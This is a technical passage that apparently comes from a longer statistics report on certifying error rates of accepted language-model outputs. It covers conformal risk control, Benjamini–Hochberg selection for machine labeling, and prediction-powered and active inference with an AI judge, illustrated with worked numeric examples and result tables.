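| Any of 1 to 5 (correct) | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8, 0, −0.2 | nothing | held back |
| 6 (wrong) | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8, −1.0, −1.2 | scores down to case 7 | accepted |
| 7 (correct) | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8, −1.0, −0.2 | scores down to case 5 | held back |

The gate accepts the next case in only one of the seven draws, and that case is wrong, so the error rate among accepted cases is 100%. A wrong answer keeps the gate closed when it is in the calibration set, but when it is the next case, the calibration total stays low and the gate opens. Correct answers have the opposite effect, because each one helps open the gate only when it is in the calibration set.

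Step 2 of the earlier proof still holds because, over all seven cases, the loosest threshold with a total of at most 0 accepts everything, and each threshold in the table is at least as strict. Step 3 fails because the stricter thresholds hold back the six correct answers, and each one held back adds 0.2 to the total. Conformal risk control for the accept-and-wrong rate avoids this problem on the same cases. It accepts a wrong next case in one of seven draws (14.3%), which is within the 20% target.

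Drawing from a fixed pool of seven is an extreme setting, but later in 2026 *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave a counterexample with independent draws. In its population, the 10% of cases with the best scores are correct, the next 10% are wrong, the next 40% are correct and the last 40% are wrong. A gate meets a 20% target for the error rate among accepted cases if it accepts up to 12.5% of cases, or between 50% and 62.5%.

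The exact average comes from enumerating all 3,276 ways that 25 calibration cases can divide among the four groups. LEC finds a gate for 46% of calibration sets, and its accepted error rate is 20.8%. This example was found after examining 33 combinations of population and sample size, and the paper stresses that the method does not fail on every population.

The excess is also small on most real data. LEC's pooled error rate was above the target in 21 of 60 settings (three question sets, four models and five targets), usually by a few tenths of a percentage point. The excess was largest at low coverage. At a 5% target on TriviaQA, the gate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 2.6% of questions, and 7.3% of those answers were wrong.

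### How far one case can move the threshold

Angelopoulos shows how to prove average guarantees without step 3 by comparing the operator's rule with a reference rule that sees all n + 1 cases. He leaves out each case in turn, uses the operator's rule to choose the threshold from the others, and records the loss on the case left out. The operator's rule is β-stable if the expected average of these losses is at most β above the expected average loss under the reference rule. He proves that if the operator's rule is β-stable and the reference rule's expected loss is at most α − β, the operator's rule has an expected loss of at most α on the next case.

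Since the cases are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected leave-one-out average equals the expected loss on the next case. For conformal risk control with a loss that only falls, β = 0. In the seven-case example, the linear loss should average 0 or less. The reference rule that accepts everything has an average loss of −0.4/7 = −0.06, and the leave-one-out average is 0.8/7 = 0.11. The gap of 0.17 is far larger than the reserve of 0.06.

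For a gate on the accepted error rate, Angelopoulos proves that

β = 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K] / (n + 1)

is enough, where K is the largest number of places in the score ranking by which the threshold moves when one case drops out. The threshold can move a long way. With a 20% target, take five correct answers followed by a wrong one and three correct ones. LEC's total passes at the fifth answer and at no later one. If a tenth answer is correct as well, the total passes there too, and the threshold moves by five places.

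K tends to be small if the score ranks answers well, because the observed error rate crosses the target once and keeps rising. It can be large if the error rate stays near the target over a long stretch of the ranking. Even a small K matters when the target is strict. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% target, an average K of 5 gives β = 0.99%, almost the whole target.

Angelopoulos tested the approach on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on accepted images. He estimated β at 0.6% by repeatedly resampling the calibration set. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% when he tightened the target by β. *Learn then Test* at δ = 10% gave stricter gates whose results varied more. The resampled β is only an estimate with no finite-sample guarantee, so the corrected gate has no certificate either.

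Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that β, too, must be divided by coverage to get the excess error rate among accepted answers. Angelopoulos states his bound for gates without this division. An excess of 0.6% in the loss would allow the error rate among accepted answers to be one percentage point higher at 60% coverage, and ten points higher at 6% coverage.

### The repaired method and its cost

Wang, Ye and colleagues repair LEC by limiting how far the final scan can go. Their method, SC-LEC, has two versions, and the simpler and less conservative one works as follows:

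1. On one set of labeled cases, find a safe starting threshold, called the anchor, and certify its margin η. The margin is the anchor's coverage times the gap between α and its accepted error rate.
2. Calculate how many places h the threshold may move beyond the anchor. The condition is roughly (1 − α)·h ≤ (n + 1)·η, with a small allowance for the chance that the anchor fails on the final calibration data.
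3. On a second set of n labeled cases, scan the anchor and the next h scores. Take the loosest threshold at which the running total is at most 0.

By symmetry of the ranks, the next case falls between the anchor and the last score in the scan with probability at most h/(n + 1). If it falls there, its loss exceeds α by at most 1 − α. The anchor's margin is large enough to offset this excess even if every extra answer is wrong, so the argument doesn't need the loss to fall as the gate tightens.

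In one run on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a certified margin of 0.0806 at a 20% error target, and h was 275, about a tenth of the 2,738 final calibration cases. Over 100 runs, coverage rose from 67.3% at the anchor to 77.5%, and the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5.4% to 7.8%. Of the extra answers, 23.4% were wrong, which is above the target, but the overall error rate stayed well below 20% because the anchor's error rate was so low.

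With 95% probability over the data used to certify the anchor, the accepted error rate is at most α on average over the final calibration sets. This guarantee does not cover the particular threshold that the final scan returns.

The table shows the drawback of the repair on TriviaQA, with coverage at a 20% target and the accepted error rate in parentheses. Learn then Test runs exact binomial tests on 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and δ = 5%. The table lists this method twice, once with the 2,490 labels that LEC uses and once with the 5,976 that the repaired method needs for its two steps.

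| Model | LEC | Repaired method | Learn then Test, 2,490 labels | Learn then Test, 5,976 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.7% (19.9%) | 0.4% (12.2%) | 25.6% (14.1%) | 27.9% (15.6%) |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.8% (20.2%) | 39.0% (10.4%) | 55.9% (16.1%) | 57.7% (16.9%) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.0% (20.2%) | 5.8% (10.5%) | 28.6% (14.7%) | 30.4% (15.8%) |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 39.2% (19.9%) | 23.3% (9.1%) | 32.8% (14.6%) | 34.4% (15.8%) |

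The other version of the repair, which bounds the stability gap itself, accepted no answers from any of the four models. The models are wrong on 39% to 55% of questions under exact matching, so an anchor with a low error rate accepts few answers and has a small margin. For the 7-billion-parameter model, certification found an anchor in only 2 of 100 runs.

Learn then Test accepted more answers than the repaired method in 51 of the 60 settings, even with the smaller set of labels. In three settings, neither method accepted any answers. The repaired method accepted more in the other six, all on a set of science questions where both accepted more than 99% of answers. Learn then Test also gives the stronger guarantee, because its 95% applies to the gate in use.

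Part of the gap comes from the choice of anchor. The main experiments used the anchor with the largest certified margin. If the method instead starts from the loosest anchor that passes certification, coverage on CommonsenseQA with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rises from 77.5% to nearly 100%, about the same as Learn then Test. On TriviaQA, coverage stays lower for all four models, at 0.4%, 53.2%, 6.0% and 26.8%.

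Stricter targets are even harder to meet. At a 5% target on TriviaQA, the repaired method accepted nothing for any model, and Learn then Test accepted at most 0.4% of questions. For a 1% target, suppose an anchor accepts half of all cases and makes no errors. With 20 candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the repaired method needs about 3,900 labeled cases just to certify that the anchor has a positive margin. The exact binomial test with the same correction needs 597 accepted cases, or about 1,200 labeled ones. It needs fewer because it uses only accepted cases, while the bound on the margin averages over all cases, including the half that the anchor holds back, which adds uncertainty.

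## Labeling whole datasets by machine with a bounded share of wrong labels

Suppose the company wants to sort an archive of 10,000 old customer messages by topic. A model proposes a label for every message, and an employee labels the messages where the company doesn't trust the model. The company has all the proposed labels before it has to accept any, so it can count how many a given threshold would accept, whereas with a gate on live traffic it could only estimate that number.

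Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed a method for such batches, with job applicants and drug candidates as their main examples. The method gives each item a p-value, then uses a multiple-testing rule to decide which items to accept.

### Ranking an output against known mistakes

The company draws n messages from the archive at random, an employee labels them, and the company marks those that the model got wrong. For each remaining message j, the conformal p-value is

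p = (1 + number of wrong calibration cases that score at least as high as j) / (n + 1).

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) gives the formula in this form. Jin and Candès allow a wider family of scores and recommend a "clipped" one that gives the same ranking. A small p-value means few of the model's known mistakes scored as well as this output. Correct calibration cases count only toward n.

For a random message, the probability that its label is wrong and its p-value is at most t is no more than t. Accepting every message with a p-value of at most 10% therefore limits the probability that a message is both accepted and wrongly labeled to 10%, as conformal risk control does. The share of wrong labels among the accepted messages can still exceed 10%.

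Jin and Candès show how large the difference can be on a set of molecules of which only 3% are active against an HIV target. When they selected the molecules that a conformal prediction set with 90% confidence declared active, which means accepting p-values up to 10%, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. This share is so high because 1,000 such molecules include only 30 active ones, while the 10% limit lets through up to 100 inactive ones. Even at 99% confidence, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive.

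### The Benjamini–Hochberg step by hand

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, adapts the limit on the p-value to the number of items accepted. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α·k/m. It then accepts the items with the k smallest p-values, including any whose p-value is above its own limit.

In one example, a batch has ten messages, the target share of wrong labels is 10%, and there are 49 calibration cases. The model got eight of the 49 wrong, and those eight had scores of 0.93, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.30.

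| k | Score | Wrong calibration cases at or above it | p-value | Limit (k × 1%) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 2% | 1% | no |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0 | 2% | 2% | yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 2% | 3% | yes |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 4% | 4% | yes |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1 | 4% | 5% | yes |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1 | 4% | 6% | yes |
| 7 | 0.79 | 2 | 6% | 7% | yes |
| 8 | 0.70 | 3 | 8% | 8% | yes |
| 9 | 0.61 | 4 | 10% | 9% | no |
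| 10 | 0.40 | 7 | 16% | 10% | no |

The largest k that passes is 8, so the company accepts eight labels and an employee handles the other two messages. With a Bonferroni correction, each p-value would have to be at most 1%, and the company would accept no labels.

The comparison amounts to estimating the error rate among the accepted labels. At a threshold of 0.70, the estimated number of wrong labels in the batch is 10 × 4/50 = 0.8, which is 10% of the eight accepted. At 0.61, it is 1.0, or 11% of the nine accepted.

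### Why the average stays below the target

The procedure bounds the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong items in the accepted batch:

false discovery rate = E[wrong accepted items / accepted items],

where an empty batch counts as zero. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, treat the bound in a way that leads to a short proof for right-or-wrong labels without tied scores. Take any one item j in the batch:

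1. Put item j together with the n calibration cases. For a threshold t, let N be the number of wrong cases among these n + 1 that score at least t, and let r be one plus the number of other batch items that do.
2. Let T be the loosest threshold at which m·N/(n + 1) ≤ α·r. Swapping item j with a calibration case leaves T unchanged, because N treats all n + 1 cases alike and r doesn't involve them.
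3. By symmetry, item j is one of the N wrong cases above T with probability N/(n + 1). When it is, T accepts the same items as the Benjamini–Hochberg step, and r is the number accepted. Item j then adds 1/r to the wrong share.
4. The expected contribution of item j is therefore at most N/((n + 1)·r), which is at most α/m by step 2. The m items together contribute at most α.

The proof needs the calibration cases and the batch to be exchangeable, and drawing the calibration cases at random from the dataset ensures this. The argument for LEC in the previous section failed because correct calibration answers helped to open the gate. This method counts the accepted items in the batch, and the correctness of the calibration answers matters only through the number of wrong ones.

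### A batch guarantee or a fixed gate

The accepted error rate of a fixed gate describes one threshold applied to future traffic, whereas the false discovery rate is an average over calibration sets and batches, with the threshold recalculated for each batch. Whether the procedure accepts an item depends on the rest of the batch. Without the three best messages in the example, it would accept only three of the remaining seven, and the message with a score of 0.70 would go to the employee.

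The false discovery rate counts a batch with no accepted outputs as zero, so it can differ widely from the accepted error rate. If every output of a model is wrong, any gate that accepts anything has an accepted error rate of 100%, but a procedure with a false discovery rate of 10% can still accept some of these outputs in one batch out of ten. The false discovery rate also weights batches equally, however many outputs are accepted from each. For large batches, the previous section's example of gates with 80% and 5% coverage has a false discovery rate of 8%, although only 1.8% of all accepted outputs are wrong.

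A bound on the false discovery rate is useful to someone who labels many datasets or screens many lists of candidates, if each false lead does about the same harm. Replies to customers have to go out one at a time, so they need a fixed gate. If the company will label only one archive and must answer for that one, the false discovery rate is little help because it is an average over hypothetical archives. The company can instead have an employee check a random sample of the accepted labels, using the sample sizes given earlier for finite batches.

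### Seven datasets labeled by machine

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, tested the approach on photographs, multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. They used 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target for the photographs and multiple-choice questions, and 100 to 300 cases and a 5% target for the mathematics and programming tasks. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with random splits and compared the results with those of the 2017 threshold method, run at 80% confidence.

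Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of the batch accepted and, in parentheses, the average share of wrong labels among those accepted.

| Dataset and model | Target | Model's error | 2017 method | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 10% | 22.9% | 66.1% (7.7%) | 72.8% (10.0%) |
| ImageNet-V2, CLIP | 10% | 47.8% | 3.9% (2.2%) | 20.4% (9.9%) |
| MedMCQA (medical questions), Qwen3-32B | 10% | 33.4% | 15.7% (4.6%) | 38.3% (9.9%) |
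| MMLU (academic questions), Llama-3.1-70B | 10% | 18.2% | 73.1% (7.7%) | 80.1% (10.0%) |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5% | 5.2% | 42.9% (1.7%) | 94.9% (4.7%) |
| MATH-L5 (hard problems), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 5% | 6.0% | 1.2% (11.3%) | 51.3% (4.7%) |
| HumanEval+ (programming), Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5% | 2.3% | 1.0% (0.6%) | 100% (2.4%) |

In all twelve settings with a 10% target, the average share of wrong labels was between 9.8% and 10.0%, and the method accepted 7 to 23 percentage points more of the data than the 2017 method. Much of this gap comes from the method's weaker guarantee, which holds only on average and so needs no safety margin. In the last row, the model's own error rate is already below the target, so no gate is needed.

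The 11.3% in the table probably does not show a failure of the 2017 certificate. A gate that accepts 1.2% of problems accepts three or four of the 300 calibration cases, but a 5% bound at 80% confidence requires at least 32 accepted cases with no errors, even without correcting for the search. The 2017 search returns its last gate whether or not it passed, so the comparison seems to include gates that did not pass and should not have been used.

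Huang and colleagues also measured how often a single run exceeds the target. On MMLU with Qwen3-32B and 1,000 calibration cases, the share of wrong labels exceeded the 10% target in 48% of runs, but exceeded 11.4% in only a tenth of runs. With 100 calibration cases, it exceeded 13.9% in a tenth of runs.

The score affected how much data the method could accept. On MATH-L5 with a 2.5% error target, the method accepted 27% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's correct answers when the score was based on the model's least confident passages, and 95% when it was based on agreement among repeated answers. Part of the gain came from better answers, since the error rate before selection fell from 8.9% to 6.2%.

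The guarantee covers one batch from a fixed model. When Huang and colleagues put their selection rule into a system that retrains its classifier between rounds of labeling, 5.6% of the accepted labels on a set of handwritten digits were wrong, against a 5% target. They point out that the rounds may violate the assumption of independent draws, and that bounds for separate rounds don't guarantee a bound for all of them combined.

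They also tested whether the accepted labels are useful for training. On synthetic data, adding about 6,100 machine-labeled cases to 2,000 human-labeled ones raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier from 64.9% to 69.6%. Another classifier, XGBoost, started at 59.8% and gained only 0.3 points from about 4,000 added cases. The comparison left out the 2,000 human labels used for calibration, which could have been training data instead.

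### When the model is rarely wrong

Huang and colleagues compute each output's p-value by ranking it only among the wrong calibration cases and dividing the rank by the number of those cases plus one. If n₀ calibration cases are wrong, an output that scores above all of them has a p-value of 1/(n₀ + 1) without random tie-breaking. Their method breaks ties at random, so the p-value is a random number between zero and 1/(n₀ + 1).

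This floor is a problem for accurate models. A model with a 2% error rate makes about 20 mistakes in 1,000 calibration cases, so the floor is 1/21, or 4.8%. At a 1% target, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit never exceeds 1%, so no output can pass without random tie-breaking. Lowering the floor to 1% takes 99 wrong cases, or about 4,950 labels. Random tie-breaking lets a few outputs through, but on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the plain procedure accepted only 0.1% of the correct answers at a 5% target.

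To fix this, Huang and colleagues multiply the limit by (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), which raised that figure to 94.8%. The factor n₀ + 1 then cancels from both sides of the comparison, leaving n + 1 in the denominator of the p-value. The corrected rule is therefore the same as that of Jin and Candès with the clipped score, although Huang and colleagues present it as new. It improves on the plain procedure but not on the earlier method.

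With n + 1 in the denominator, the floor is 1/(n + 1), and the method can accept a share c of the batch only if

(1 + W) / (n + 1) ≤ α·c,

where W is the number of wrong calibration cases above the threshold. At a 1% target, 99 labels are enough only if the method accepts the whole batch, and 199 only if it accepts at least half. With 999 labels, it has to accept at least 10% of the batch if W is zero, and each wrong calibration case above the threshold raises this minimum by another 10 points. If the model makes 20 mistakes among the 999, a threshold that accepts 90% of the batch can let through at most eight of them.

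If the calibration set contains no mistakes, the score has no effect. Every p-value is then a random number between 0 and 1, and the method accepts the whole batch once α·(n + 1) reaches 1, which takes 99 calibration labels for a 1% target. Huang and colleagues observed this on HumanEval+, where one model solved all but one of 164 problems. They used 100 problems for calibration and 64 as the batch. In the 39% of splits where the mistake fell in the batch, the method accepted all 64 answers, and 1.56% of them were wrong. In the other splits the batch contained no wrong answers, so the error rate averaged over all splits was 0.61%.

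The average share of wrong labels can meet a target even when every fully accepted batch misses it. Suppose a model is wrong on 1.5% of 10,000 messages, and the company has 99 calibration labels and a 1% target. With probability 0.985⁹⁹, or 22%, the model gets all 99 right and the company accepts the whole batch. Otherwise it accepts almost nothing, because every message in the batch would have to outscore the model's known mistakes. The average wrong share is about 0.3%, but every batch the company accepts in full has about 1.5% wrong labels.

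### Graded losses

Bai and Jin extend the method from right-or-wrong labels to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of findings on which an AI-written radiology report differs from an expert's. A p-value describes how often something happens, which suits right-or-wrong labels. For graded losses, Bai and Jin instead use a risk-adjusted e-value, a number E ≥ 0 for each case such that the average of E times the case's unknown loss L is at most 1.

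If the gate accepts a case only when its e-value E is at least 1/α, then the loss L of an accepted case is at most α·E·L. Since E·L has expected value at most 1, the average loss over all cases, counting held-back ones as zero, is at most α. To bound the average loss per accepted case in a batch of m, the method uses the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which accepts the k cases with the largest e-values, for the largest k at which each of them is at least m/(α·k).

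The e-value compares a case with the calibration cases above a common threshold. For a case that clears the threshold, it is

E = (n + 1) / (total loss of the calibration cases above the threshold + loss of this case),

and it is zero for a case that does not. If the threshold treats all n + 1 cases alike, each case's loss divided by this total is its share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. Multiplied by n + 1, they average 1. The loss of the new case is unknown, so the method takes the smallest e-value over all losses between 0 and 1.

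The better of the two guarantees depends on the use. A clinician reads one report at a time and needs each accepted report to be reliable, so a bound per accepted case suits this use. If experts check 20 findings in each report, a 5% target allows accepted reports to differ from the expert's on one finding on average. A hospital that plans beds from predicted lengths of stay may care more about the total error. With 50 patients a day, limiting the average loss over all patients to α keeps the expected total at or below 50·α a day, however many predictions the gate accepts.

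Bai and Jin applied the method to both tasks. For intensive-care stays, they defined the loss as the squared prediction error and used a partly simulated dataset with daily batches of 50 patients. They report that the method kept the accumulated error within its limit. For right-or-wrong labels, the general method never accepts more items than the 2022 method, and it accepts the same items if the unknown loss is set to 1 and the method's internal limit equals α.

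## Adding model predictions and targeted labeling to save human labels

The company that drafts customer replies has far more accepted drafts than its employees can check. A judge, an AI model that labels each draft as correct or wrong, could label 100,000 of them, but it makes mistakes. If the company treated the judge's verdicts as human labels, it would measure how often the judge labels a draft as wrong, which can be well above or below the true error rate. Two families of methods use the verdicts to estimate the error rate more precisely from a small number of human labels. One corrects the average of the judge's verdicts, and the other also chooses which drafts the employees check.

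### Correcting the judge's average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the correction its current name and form, building on older methods from survey sampling. Let F = 1 if the judge flags an accepted draft as wrong and F = 0 if it doesn't, and let L be the human label as before. With N unlabeled and n human-labeled accepted drafts, the estimate of the accepted error rate is

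(average of F over the N unlabeled drafts) + (average of L − F over the n labeled drafts).

Suppose the judge flags 1,395 of 100,000 unlabeled drafts, or 1.4%. Employees check another 1,000 randomly chosen drafts and find that the judge flagged five correct ones and missed one wrong one. The correction is (1 − 5)/1,000 = −0.4%, so the estimate is 1.0%. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is, because the judge's expected flag rate is the same in both samples and cancels out.

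A good judge reduces the variance of the estimate, which is

Var(L − F)/n + Var(F)/N.

The second term is small when N is large. The first depends on how often the judge and the employees disagree. With human labels alone, the variance is Var(L)/n, and Var(L) is 0.0099 at a 1% error rate.

Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong, and a judge catches 90% of the wrong drafts and flags 0.5% of the correct ones. The judge then misses a wrong draft in 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases and flags a correct one in 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.495% of cases. Var(L − F) is about 0.0059, only 40% below Var(L). If the judge flags 0.05% of correct drafts instead, the variance falls to 0.0015, and the company needs about 85% fewer human labels for the same precision.

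False alarms have this much influence because there are 99 correct drafts for every wrong one. If the first judge caught all the wrong drafts instead of 90% of them, the variance would fall from 0.0059 to 0.0049. Halving its false alarms instead would lower the variance to 0.0035. If it raised false alarms on more than about 0.9% of correct drafts, the correction would be noisier than the human labels alone.

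### Power tuning

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent a poor judge from making the estimate worse. They multiply the judge's contribution by a factor λ, so the estimate becomes

average of L + λ·(average of F over unlabeled drafts − average of F over labeled drafts).

With λ = 0 the company ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it gets the original estimate. The variance is lowest at

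λ = Cov(L, F) / ((1 + n/N)·Var(F)).

For right-or-wrong verdicts and a large N, this is the error rate among flagged drafts minus the error rate among unflagged ones. When few drafts are wrong, it is nearly the share of flagged drafts that are wrong. The table assumes that 1% of drafts are wrong, that the judges catch 90% of those, and that N is much larger than n.

| False alarms among correct drafts | Variance per label with λ = 1 | Best λ | Variance per label with best λ |
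|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0015 | 0.95 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5% | 0.0059 | 0.64 | 0.0042 |
| 2% | 0.0204 | 0.31 | 0.0072 |
| No judge | 0.0099 | – | 0.0099 |

The judge in the third row doubles the variance without tuning and lowers it by about a quarter with tuning. The company has to estimate the best λ from data, and *PPI++* shows that tuning is "essentially never worse" than either alternative in large samples. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that variants of prediction-powered inference also have more power than their own test, which corrects for the judge's measured error rates. The next section covers that approach.

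### Normal approximations with a handful of errors

The intervals in these papers mostly assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution, whose variance the company estimates from the sample. This is reasonable when the judge and employees disagree on many outputs in the sample. At a 1% error rate with a good judge, they may disagree on one or none.

Suppose a gate has an error rate of exactly 1%, and the judge flags 90% of wrong drafts and 0.05% of correct ones. The judge then flags 0.95% of all drafts, a share the company knows almost exactly after a million unlabeled drafts. Employees check 1,000 drafts, and in 22% of such samples they agree with the judge every time. The correction and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the upper bound is about 0.95% plus a small allowance for the unlabeled sample. The company would issue a 1% certificate because the sample happened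 to contain none of the judge's mistakes. Including other samples that put the bound below 1%, the gate passes about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* also gives a version that is valid in finite samples. It splits the failure allowance δ between two bounds, one for the judge's average and one for the correction, and adds the bounds. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapt the idea to choosing thresholds and offer two bounds.

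The general bound needs no split. It gives each labeled draft its own block of N/n unlabeled drafts and adds L − F for the labeled draft to the judge's average over the block. The resulting n numbers are independent, and their average is the estimate above. A betting bound, which works like the running product in the section on sample sizes, then gives an upper limit. The bound is looser because the numbers range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1.

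The second bound is for right-or-wrong labels. Every wrong draft is either flagged by the judge or missed, so

accepted error rate ≤ P(judge flags the draft) + P(draft is wrong and judge misses it).

Both terms are probabilities of yes-or-no events, so the company can compute an exact binomial bound for each, with allowances δ₁ and δ₂ that add up to δ. Einbinder and colleagues recommend a much smaller allowance for the first term because the unlabeled sample is so large. The sum of the two bounds is valid no matter how inaccurate the judge is. But it doesn't subtract false alarms, so it overstates the error rate by at least the share of drafts that the judge wrongly flags.

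Either bound can replace the plain binomial bound in fixed-sequence testing. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the procedure from *Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* is equivalent to fixed-sequence testing and therefore also works for error rates that don't fall steadily.

### Two experiments with few labels

Einbinder and colleagues first experimented with ImageNet photographs, using lists of categories that may omit the true category at most 15% of the time. The probability of missing this target was to be at most δ = 10%. A classifier with 81% accuracy labeled the images that had no human label. With 130 human-labeled images, the version based on the normal approximation missed the target in 18 of 100 random splits. The exact two-part bound worked best in small samples, and the general bound overtook it as the number of labels grew. Treating the classifier's guesses as true labels failed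 because the lists nearly always contain the classifier's first guess.

The researchers also replaced some of the classifier's wrong labels with true ones. As the labels became more accurate, the results varied less between splits and came closer to the target. The results stayed somewhat conservative even with accurate labels, which the researchers attribute to the split of δ.

The second experiment is closer to an acceptance gate. A small language model reads film reviews piece by piece and may stop early once it is confident enough of the verdict. The target was for early stopping to turn a right answer into a wrong one on less than 10% of the reviews the model had stopped on by any given point, with δ = 1%. The model also labeled 50,000 reviews with about 93% accuracy.

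With 300 human labels, half of them used to choose candidate thresholds, the two-part bound let the model stop earlier than human labels alone did at most points, while the general bound never let it stop early. With 4,000 labels, the order reversed and the two-part bound lost its advantage. All methods kept the loss in accuracy within the limit. Targets of 10% and 15% allow many errors in the sample, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform at a 1% target.

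Power tuning also uses up some labels if the guarantee has to hold in finite samples, since the company can't estimate λ from the cases it uses for the bound. Einbinder and colleagues set aside 200 of 2,000 labeled images to estimate λ. The tuned bound was better when the classifier's labels were poor and slightly worse when they were good.

### No errors in the labeled sample

A judge doesn't help if the employees find no errors in the n labels. There are then no missed errors either, so the second term of the two-part bound is 1 − δ₂^(1/n). This term alone is larger than the plain binomial bound, 1 − δ^(1/n), because δ₂ is smaller than δ, and the first term only adds to it.

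With δ₁ = 0.5% and δ₂ = 4.5%, 299 clean labels give a bound of 1.04% even if the judge flags none of 100,000 drafts, compared with 0.997% from the plain formula. If the judge flags 500 drafts, the first term is 0.56%, and the company needs about 700 clean labels to reach 1%. The general bound needs at least 901 labels to reach 1%, even when the judge flags nothing and the sample has no errors, because of its wide range of possible values.

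No other method can do better without assuming something about the judge, because the judge might miss every error the model makes. Its verdicts would then be uninformative, and the company would need the same 299 clean labels as without a judge.

The judge can help once the sample contains errors and the judge has caught most of them. Suppose employees find 13 errors in 2,000 drafts. The plain bound is 1.03%, just above the 1% target. If the judge caught 12 of the 13 and flags 650 of 100,000 unlabeled drafts, the two-part bound is 0.72% + 0.24% = 0.96%, and the gate passes. The judge must very rarely flag correct drafts, though. If the gate's true error rate is 0.5% and the judge flags 0.5% of correct drafts, it would flag 0.95% of all drafts, which leaves almost nothing of the 1% for the errors it misses.

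### Labeling uncertain cases more often

So far the employees have checked drafts at random. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, send them more often to the cases where the model is likely to be wrong. Each draft i in a pool of N gets its own probability πᵢ of a human check. For a checked draft, the estimate divides the correction by that probability:

estimate = average over the pool of F + (L − F)·(1 if checked, 0 if not)/π.

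If the employees check one in twenty drafts of some kind, each mistake that they find there stands for twenty. This makes the estimate right on average for any choice of probabilities above zero. Its variance is

(1/N)·(Var(L) + E[(L − F)²·(1/π − 1)]),

and it is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared mistake, E[(L − F)² | draft]. For right-or-wrong labels, that is the square root of the probability that the judge is wrong about the draft.

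Suppose the company has 10,000 accepted drafts, an error rate of 1% and a budget of 1,000 checks. The judge is unsure about 1,000 drafts and wrong on 5% of them. It is confident about the other 9,000 and wrong on 0.1% of them. That makes 59 wrong verdicts, about as many as the judge with 0.5% false alarms would give.

| Rule for choosing drafts | Checks among the 1,000 unsure | Checks among the 9,000 confident | Standard error of the estimate |
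|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all | 100 | 900 | 0.25 points |
| Proportional to the judge's chance of being wrong | 847 | 153 | 0.25 points |
| Halfway between these two | 474 | 526 | 0.17 points |
| Proportional to the square root of that chance | 440 | 560 | 0.17 points |

The second rule is no better than checking at random, even though it is the obvious choice. It finds most of the mistakes among the drafts the judge is unsure about, but each of the few it finds among the confident ones counts for 59 drafts. These two effects cancel exactly, whatever the numbers, if the judge's estimated chances of being wrong are accurate. The third rule does almost as well as the best one, and matching the third rule by checking drafts at random would take about 2,300 labels.

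For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès start from the second rule, estimate the model's chance of being wrong from its stated probability, and mix the rule with uniform sampling. The mixture also sets a minimum probability of checking each draft, without which a judge that is confidently wrong can ruin the estimate. If the company checked the confident drafts with a probability of 0.1%, a single error found among them would count as 1,000 drafts and raise the estimated error rate by ten percentage points. With the halfway mixture, every draft has at least a 5% chance of being checked, so no mistake can count as more than 20 drafts.

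Rare errors cause the same problem here. In the example, the judge is wrong about nine of the 9,000 confident drafts, and under the halfway rule the employees miss all nine about 58% of the time. Both the estimate and its estimated variance then leave out these errors. The main intervals in *Active Statistical Inference* rely on the normal approximation, although some of the results have finite-sample versions.

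Targeting doesn't reduce the 299 clean labels needed either. The company must rule out the possibility that all the errors are among the confident drafts, at a rate of 1.11%, which takes 269 clean checks there. It must also rule out the possibility that they are all among the unsure drafts, at a rate of 10%, which takes another 29. The total is 298, about the same as with random checks.

### Measured savings

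Zrnic and Candès measured how many labels their method saves when 90% intervals are equally wide. They compared it with human labels alone and with prediction-powered inference on a uniform random sample.

| Quantity estimated | Saved against human labels alone | Saved against uniform sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
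| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation between age and income in California, controlling for sex | about 80% | over 60% |
| Odds ratio for two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20% to 25% |

In the first, third and fourth rows, most of the method's savings over using human labels alone come from adding the predictions or from the size of the model's mistakes. Neither carries over to an error rate of 1%, where only ten drafts in a thousand are wrong, whereas an approval rate averages many yeses and many noes.

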